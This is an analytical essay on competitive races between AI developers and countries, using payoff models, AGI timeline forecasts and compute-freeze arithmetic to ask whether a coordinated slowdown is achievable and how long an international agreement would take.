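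If the total risk ahead is only 1 percent, the left side falls to about 0.0009, so another month of delay is not worth taking at Bostrom's death rate. At the actual death rate, d is about 0.0006, so the month is just worth taking, but even a small overhang could change that.

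## Why developers do not slow down alone

A month of delay can be worthwhile if everyone takes it but a bad choice for a company or country that takes it alone. Whether rivals can slow down together depends partly on what each would do if it expected the others to slow down.

### One choice, two different games

In an example from Gan, two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if they make the same choice, and a country that races alone gets all of it. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and holding back subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy all the value. Its probability is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. If neither races, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

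The top two rows of the table give the payoffs in Gan's example, with A's payoff before B's. The bottom two apply the same formula to a case where one country racing alone is as dangerous as two racing each other.

| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | A's choice | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hold back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| 20% | Race | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| 40% | Hold back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
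| 40% | Race | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

With a 20 percent risk, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1.0 although each could have had 2.5. With a 40 percent risk, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since racing would give it only 2.2, but it should still race if it expects the rival to race. Economists call this an assurance game, and some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma. Grace's mixed game, in which the best choice is to copy the rival, is another example.

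With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the lone racer's risk passes 34 percent. So the type of game depends on whether one reckless developer is nearly as dangerous as two. People who think the danger comes mainly from rushing to beat a rival will put the lone racer's risk fairly low, because a country without one has time to be careful. If they instead think nobody knows how to control such systems, they will put it almost as high as the risk when both race.

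Caring more about survival does not have the same effect. If survival were worth 5 instead of 1 and the lone racer's risk were 20 percent, each country would want to race only if the other held back, so each would try to make the other hold back. If survival were worth more than 8, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes two of its payoffs. At first, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. The paper lowers the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because a race increases several separate dangers, including a war to stop the other side from winning. It then lowers the payoff from racing alone to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not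 be able to dominate the rest. Its rival could be close behind, or could steal the model or sabotage the data centre.

These revisions weaken the case for racing but don't quite overturn it. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back now both yield 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than losing to the rival, in which case holding back would be the better choice.

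In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before states would pause rather than race. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins while pausing has none. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize that only the winner enjoys, and racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. By their equations, both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they play an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

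In this model, when two states are unequal, the leader may pause while the follower races. This happens if the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe would be about 1 to 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. The leader is willing to pause because it would still win about two times in three, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a full stop.

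*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. If the catastrophe would hit everyone and the winner gains a large advantage, players race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. The disagreement is largely about whether one player's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a careful state sometimes wins. If restraint only changed which country caused the catastrophe, the severity of the catastrophe would not affect the decision.

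Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also raises the risk of war between great powers. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Payoff tables with two choices don't show how much safety developers give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, where e is their enmity. At the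 maximum enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

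With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how capable they or their rivals are makes teams more dangerous, because they can judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and two teams that know they are close in capability both cut corners. Halving the enmity between five teams lowers the chance of disaster to between 20 and 45 percent, depending on what they know.

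Both effects have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

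*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* further qualifies the finding about knowledge. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly decides the race.

Later work supports the finding about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

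In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. In an actual slowdown, however, a developer that can see a rival speed up can react.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold is the level of capability that people can currently handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm is above the threshold. The risk rises or stays the same as the leader moves further above it.

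Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant rate of disaster at which a permanent race starting from the threshold would have the same value to the firms as it actually does. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

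- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together, no equilibrium keeps both firms at the threshold forever.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, the extra growth that a firm gets from its own racing, both restraint and racing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

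In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If both firms keep pace with safety, each firm's future is worth 0.40 per unit of its current profit. If they race permanently, it is worth 0.345. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then rejoins the race when the rival catches up, gets 0.340, because it gives up its lead for a short period of safety.

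The threat of a future race can keep both firms at the better outcome. Each keeps pace with the safety threshold as long as the other does, and races forever if the other departs from it. This works only if both firms prefer restraint to a mutual race at every capability level they will later reach. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. For the same reason, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If the firms expect each other to race, neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone.

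Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. With a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, racing is the only possible outcome for the firms in this example when g is 0.5. If g rose to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and restraint would become possible. But firms already far above the threshold may keep racing, since waiting for safety to catch up would reduce their growth and leave them exposed to the danger in the meantime.

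Firms find it harder to hold back when they cannot see each other's progress. If rivals see a model only after its release, a firm can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. When the danger is moderate, firms then hold back only if the delay before rivals find out is short, so placing outside evaluators inside the labs could help by revealing progress sooner. Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite, that seeing rivals' progress makes restraint harder. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use what they learn to punish a firm that stops holding back.

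The model makes restraint look easier than it is by assuming that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and that keeping to it carries no risk. Real companies disagree about where the threshold is and may already be above it. But the model also assumes that firms care only about profit, and a firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else would have more reason to hold back.

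### The prize for coming first

Gan's model of competing labs gives less reason to expect voluntary restraint. Three labs each devote a fixed share of compute to capability research for the whole takeoff period, so they cannot punish a rival that speeds up. They compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

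Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule set for the labs' joint benefit, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A lab choosing alone requires about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.75 points come from the later profits and from the lab counting only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5 points come from the better odds of winning the prize that the lab would give up by delaying.

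| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06%; its rivals use 35% | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that would come from applying the same limit to every lab. Its rivals slow somewhat in response but continue to race.

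The number of labs matters in this model, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues'. Two labs would take almost 28 months and run a 53 percent risk, while four would take less than 15 months and run an 81 percent risk. If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Gan points out that real open-source releases come late and leave out private research, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

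These results depend on how strongly the market rewards speed, which nobody has measured. Gan set this reward at a level that makes labs put half their compute into research, so the model does not predict the 18-month race. The comparison between one lab holding back and all labs following a common rule is more informative. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which a firm that slows down alone also gains little.

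### One country pauses alone

Gan's two-country scenario builds on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and copying initially accounts for 81 percent of its progress. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and catching up takes 12 months. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, the follower covers about 69 percent of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

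Gan inferred the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying by working backwards from the 12-month catch-up time. In the simpler version, copying would have to supply only 58 percent of that progress if the lead were eight months, and 94 percent if it were four. A follower that relied more on its own research would catch up sooner. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

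A leader can slow down for longer than it can stop, provided that it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the scenario, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. If the leader gave only 0.5 percent to capability research and 25 percent to safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stays ahead, slowing down shrinks its lead, which leaves less time for a complete halt later.

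A single American company has less room to pause than the country as a whole, because its closest rivals include other American companies with similar amounts of compute.

### Competition law, investors and distrust

An agreement between rival companies to slow down may conflict with competition law, because agreeing to develop better products later can resemble agreeing to restrict supply. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance on research joint ventures and setting technical standards. Authorities judge those that qualify under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. Gan suggests keeping agreements on safety standards and the pace of research separate from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from the law would be harmless.

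A joint slowdown carries a real risk of abuse. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether companies agreed to slow down because they feared a catastrophe or new competitors. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His claim is easier to accept for steps a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, than for a shared limit on the pace of development.

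Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards stock offerings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while its safety efforts continued. People who buy shares in a frontier company pay partly for the chance that it will lead the market. In Gan's model, the prize for leadership is half of the industry's final value. If it were a quarter, racing labs would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

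Distrust can keep a race going even when both sides would prefer to stop. In the assurance game with a 40 percent risk, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling, because a country that races persuades its rival that it must race too. They cite a 2025 review that found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or investment that the country was racing to AGI. If American leaders wrongly believed it was and raced in response, they might have led China to race too.

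Rivals that trust each other's word may still disagree about the danger. Suppose lab A puts the risk from one lab racing alone at 40 percent and lab B puts it at 20. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, although it would have held back if B shared its estimate. A lab that sees more danger also has more reason to bargain. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, but by only 21 points if it is 25 percent.

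### Company agreements and binding law

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

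In Gan's model, such an accord can make development safer but does not slow it. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute under the accord, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would use part of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute by taking compute away from customers. If the labs kept the same safety share and also followed a common rule on capability research, the risk would be 4 percent.

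In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that a pledge could last if the danger is high enough and each company can quickly see what the others are doing. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI has said it will accept this too. These evaluators would provide some of that visibility. But a company that has made no such promise could continue development in private, and its rivals would have to decide whether to wait for it.

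A law can change the payoffs so that restraint does not depend on trust. Suppose two companies in the same country face the prisoner's dilemma in the upper half of the first table, and the government imposes a penalty of 0.8 that is certain to follow racing. Racing alone would then yield 2.4 instead of 3.2, and a mutual race 0.2 instead of 1.0, so each company would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. The penalty must apply to speed, however, because turning the accord's four measures into law would make them binding but, as Gan notes, still let each lab choose its own pace.

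Such a law would also need political support, and ABC News lists President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Even if it passed, a national law would not bind foreign developers, and no world government can punish a country that breaks an international agreement. According to ABC News, Amodei expects joint testing of new models to be harder to agree on internationally than a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still.

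## How a timeline distribution enters the question

Governments and companies would need time to agree on the terms of a slowdown and pass any laws it requires. How much time they have depends on when critical capability arrives, which nobody knows. A timeline distribution expresses this uncertainty by giving each possible date a probability. The overall chance of a coordinated slowdown is then the average of its chance for each date, weighted by that date's probability. The amount of risk a slowdown would remove is averaged the same way, but the two averages can move in opposite directions.

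### Why a single date misleads

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide distribution, because anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. Many of those people have wide ranges themselves. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a prominent believer in short timelines. In the forecast Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, his median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10 percent chance to a date after 2050.

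Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which gives 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for all later terms. Even the most likely term has only about a third of the probability, so a diplomat who heard only "2030" and planned around one president would probably choose the wrong one.

Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will double the rate of scientific and technological progress, a threshold close to critical capability. The median is 2038, and the 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord puts the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about one in five, and reasons that a book that needs five years to have any influence therefore keeps about 80 percent of its value. The same reasoning applies to a treaty that takes five years to negotiate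 and is useless if the AI arrives first. The treaty keeps about 80 percent of its value on Ord's distribution and less than half on Kokotajlo's.

Ord also warns against two misuses of a wide distribution. A minister might take it as permission to believe the most convenient date, or might wait for the uncertainty to clear. That will probably happen only once the events are under way, when there is little time for anything but hasty measures.

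### What current forecasts measure

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. The table compares these forecasts with Ord's and the latest from the AI Futures Project, which Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

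| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, September 2026 | An AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of technological progress | 50% by 2038 |
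| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |

Legg's milestone, minimal AGI, is the least demanding. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, from The Decoder, reports his view that full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between late 2030 and late 2033. Legg was still comfortable with the 50 percent estimate in mid-September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

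The panel's milestone is much harder to reach. The system must be on sale, must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A system could reach critical capability inside a laboratory before it met any of these conditions, so an agreement may have to be in place before 2050.

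Nor is 2050 the year by which the panel gives AGI an even chance. The median expert gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if it does. Multiplying the two gives about 40 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039, and the total reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the medians come from separate answers.)

Different definitions explain only part of the gap, because the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028, even though that is about as demanding as the panel's milestone.

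### Why the forecasts are moving

The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and estimated very roughly that 80 percent of it came from using AI in research.

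Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of this report. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to score.

Small differences in present-day measurements can change a forecast substantially. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give it up. The simplest version of the model assumes that the factor by which AI speeds up coding, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2 times, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20 times. The speedup minus 1 must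 therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speedup were only 1.2 times, the top of a range that METR had measured but thought too low, reaching the threshold would take 33 months.

The recent record favours earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed in May, six months before METR's report, so the same panel might well give earlier dates now.

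Some evidence also supports keeping a good deal of probability on later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In real work, the tasks AI could reliably complete were much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts implied, and at OpenAI they lengthened more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. Because AI research is messy work, these data may be a better guide to its automation than benchmark scores.

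Some forecasters also want to persuade their audience. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis shortened his estimate for human-level AI from 5–10 years in December 2025 to 2–3 years in October 2026, but acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. The evidence from 2026 justifies shifting probability towards the next few years, but not ruling out later ones.

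### Four quantities people call timelines

Zvi lists several things that forecasters may mean by a timeline, including the arrival of a particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. For the question of a slowdown, four quantities matter:

- **Years to critical capability** is the total time for negotiation and safety research.
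- **The length of the takeoff period** is the time from automated AI engineering to AI that surpasses experts in every field.
- **Warning time** is the time between evidence clear enough to move governments and the arrival of critical capability.
- **Slowdown delay** is how much later critical capability arrives because of the slowdown itself.

A long wait for critical capability does not guarantee much warning time. In the 2050 example, governments that waited for the first automated engineer had about 15 months of warning. If they needed 24 months to reach an agreement, it would come about nine months too late. But if the leading labs voluntarily slowed down enough to add a year, governments would have about 27 months and could reach the agreement in time. A modest voluntary slowdown can therefore be valuable mainly because it leaves time to negotiate a stronger one.

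It is hard to say when a warning is clear. After METR's report, Lifland worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, so by that standard the warning time had already begun. However, a warning that alarms forecasters may not persuade the people who would have to agree to a slowdown. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had disagreed with Amodei's call for one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

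The length of the takeoff needs its own distribution. In August the AI Futures Project began to account for the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. One of the forecasters also set a minimum length of six months in a quarter of the simulated futures, to allow for steps that must happen in sequence. The forecaster also capped the length at two, five or ten years in some futures, because AI may also speed up chip design and production.

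A timeline forecast can include delay from a deliberate slowdown without anyone noticing. The AI Futures Project found that it had never settled whether its dates accounted for government intervention, and that some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. It now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute describes no such condition, so some of its experts may have chosen late dates because they expected regulation.

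Testing whether long timelines make agreement on a slowdown more plausible requires forecasts that assume no slowdown. If people expect AI to arrive late because they expect such an agreement, late dates and agreement will go together, but the agreement will be the cause.

### A likelier slowdown may be worth no more

In an invented example, critical capability arrives after a short, medium or long time. The chance of an agreement to slow down rises from 10 percent in the short case to 30 percent in the medium case and 50 percent in the long case, as it would if more years gave rivals more chances to agree. An agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe by 30 percentage points in the short case, when developers would otherwise be least prepared, by 15 in the medium case and by 5 in the long case. Two people accept all these numbers and disagree only about when critical capability will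 arrive.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast: probability | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Contribution to the chance of agreement | 5% | 9% | 10% | 24% |
| Expected cut in risk, in points | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 3.35 |
| Late forecast: probability | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| Contribution to the chance of agreement | 2% | 9% | 25% | 36% |
| Expected cut in risk, in points | 0.6 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 3.2 |

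The person with the late forecast thinks a slowdown is 36 percent likely, compared with 24 percent under the early forecast, but expects slightly less risk reduction from it. Most of the additional agreements occur if timelines are long, when each reduces risk by only 5 percentage points.

Multiplying the average cut from an agreement by the average chance of one overstates the expected cut, because agreements are least likely where they would help most. With the early forecast, the average cut is 20.5 points and the chance is 24 percent, which gives 4.9 points instead of the true 3.35. Planning for the medium case alone also gives too high a figure, 4.5 points.

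The result depends on the invented 5-point cut in the long case. If that cut were more than 6 points, the late forecast would give the larger expected benefit. This could happen if rivals with more time wrote a much better agreement, or if alignment stayed so hard that decades of ordinary research left most of the danger. So someone who cites long timelines as a reason to pursue a slowdown also has to say how much risk would remain without one.

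The example also bears on where to spend effort. With the early forecast, raising the chance of agreement by 10 points in the short case removes 1.5 points of risk, but the same increase in the long case removes only 0.1. With the late forecast, the figures are 0.6 and 0.25. Even someone who expects AI to arrive late should therefore prefer to improve the odds in the short case, unless 10 points are more than twice as hard to gain there. Ord recommends a similar hedge, giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify.

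### How many years a compute freeze adds

The number of years left also affects how much delay a given rule produces. Suppose the compute that developers use grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms triple what the same chips can do each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 13.5-fold a year. If critical capability is five years away, it requires 13.5⁵, or about 450,000, times today's effective compute.

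Now suppose governments freeze compute at its present level. Algorithms alone must supply the whole increase, at 3-fold a year. If c is the yearly growth in compute, a is the yearly growth from algorithms and T is the number of years left, the new wait is

T × ln(c × a) / ln a.

With these numbers, the freeze stretches five years to about 11.8. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year instead, it stretches five years to only 9.2, because algorithms are then the faster source of progress and the freeze doesn't slow them.

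| Years left without a freeze | With a freeze, algorithms 3-fold a year | With a freeze, algorithms 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 47.4 | 36.8 |

A freeze adds time in proportion to the years left when it begins, at 3-fold about 1.4 years for each remaining year. An early freeze therefore adds far more time than a late one, provided governments can keep it in force for decades.

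This proportion makes the average gain a poor guide. If the three waits in the table have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a freeze adds 8.9 years on average at 3-fold. But more than 60 percent of that average comes from the 20-year case, and in the most likely case the freeze adds only 2.7 years.

### When AI does the research

The rule assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, but METR's findings suggest that they no longer do. Suppose the overall pace has doubled, so that effective compute now grows about 182-fold (13.5²) a year. If compute still grows only 4.5-fold, algorithms must account for the rest, about 40-fold a year. A freeze would then turn five remaining years into seven, instead of the almost 12 calculated earlier.

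Algorithmic progress may also keep speeding up as AI improves. Suppose growth starts at the original rates, but halfway to critical capability, AI triples the speed of research on algorithms, so that algorithms then improve 27-fold a year. Without a compute freeze, critical capability arrives in 3.9 years. A freeze that starts today delays it to 7.9 years, but 3.4 of the 4 added years come before the halfway point. If governments wait until the halfway point to freeze compute, they gain only about seven months.

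METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces simple models of how AI may accelerate its own development. In the extreme case, this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The years left would then be a poor guide to how many years a freeze could add.

Chips may still hold this process back, because AI researchers run on them and need more for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how easily research labour can replace research compute. If it can do so easily, a large workforce of AI researchers could keep improving algorithms during a freeze; otherwise, the freeze would slow the algorithms too. In the example where the overall pace has doubled, a freeze that also halved the speed of algorithms research would turn five years into about 14 instead of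 seven.

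## Whether more years make agreement easier

A freeze on compute would need the consent of rival states, and states usually take years to agree on such limits, so long timelines could make agreement more likely. More years would also let engineers develop tools for checking compliance, and would give the safety field, governments and the public time to prepare. But rival developers, chip makers and companies that profit from AI would also have more time to grow.

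### How long an agreement takes

Oliver Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for dangerous training runs. The estimate starts from a "risk awareness moment", after which people fear AI enough to make extreme measures possible. If policymakers and the public both reach that point, and campaigners push hard for an agreement, Guest estimates a 40 percent chance of serious negotiations that would eventually succeed. Reaching a signed agreement would then take about four years, with a 90 percent range of two to eight years.

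The estimate starts from five groups of past agreements.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer non-nuclear states | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
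| Those on security that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average negotiating time across the five groups is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be 3.3 years, but those agreements may be the closest match to a limit on training, which also requires states to let outsiders inspect their facilities. All five groups include only talks that succeeded, which makes negotiation look faster and more reliable than it is.

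The next table uses Guest's range to estimate the chance of signing an agreement before critical capability arrives. It assumes that the time needed to sign follows a lognormal distribution, with less than two years as unlikely as more than eight.

| Time between the alarm and critical capability | Signed in time, if talks would eventually succeed | Signed in time, including the 40% chance of such talks |
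|---|---|---|
| 15 months | Less than 1% | About 0.1% |
| 3 years | 25% | 10% |
| 5 years | 70% | 28% |
| 8 years | 95% | 38% |
| 15 years | Almost 100% | 40% |

Going from three years to five adds 18 percentage points to the chance of agreement, while going from eight to 15 adds only 2. After the first eight years, the chance depends mainly on whether the two countries want an agreement. The table leaves out any years before the alarm, which help only if people use them to prepare.

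### Preparation, and what grows alongside it

Preparation can take a long time when each step depends on the one before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement and a plan for reaching it in stages. States might first have to define a dangerous training run, then register the chips that could carry one out, then test inspection methods, and only then set a limit. If each of these four steps took a year, adding diplomats would not let states finish them all in two years.

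But starting these steps early matters more than AI arriving late. Suppose the steps take four years. If critical capability is ten years away and governments begin now, they finish with six years to spare. If it is 20 years away and they wait 17 years to begin, they finish a year too late. Governments can also justify waiting more easily when the danger is distant. Guest adds that even motivated governments might negotiate slowly, to keep their options open while they learn which measures work best.

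Better verification is probably the most useful thing extra years could bring. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which reviews agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, concludes that AI agreements will need robust ways to detect cheating. These might include access to code and data centres, which states and companies have reasons to keep private. Of the steps people could take in advance, Guest favours developing and testing ways to monitor how developers use compute.

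Inspection would also become harder, because there would be more chips, spread among more owners. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as in the earlier example, a lab could repeat a given training run with a ninth of the compute after two years, and with less than half a percent of it after five. A monitoring system that covers only the largest data centres would then miss runs it was meant to catch. Extra years improve verification only if its tools advance faster than chips spread and algorithms improve.

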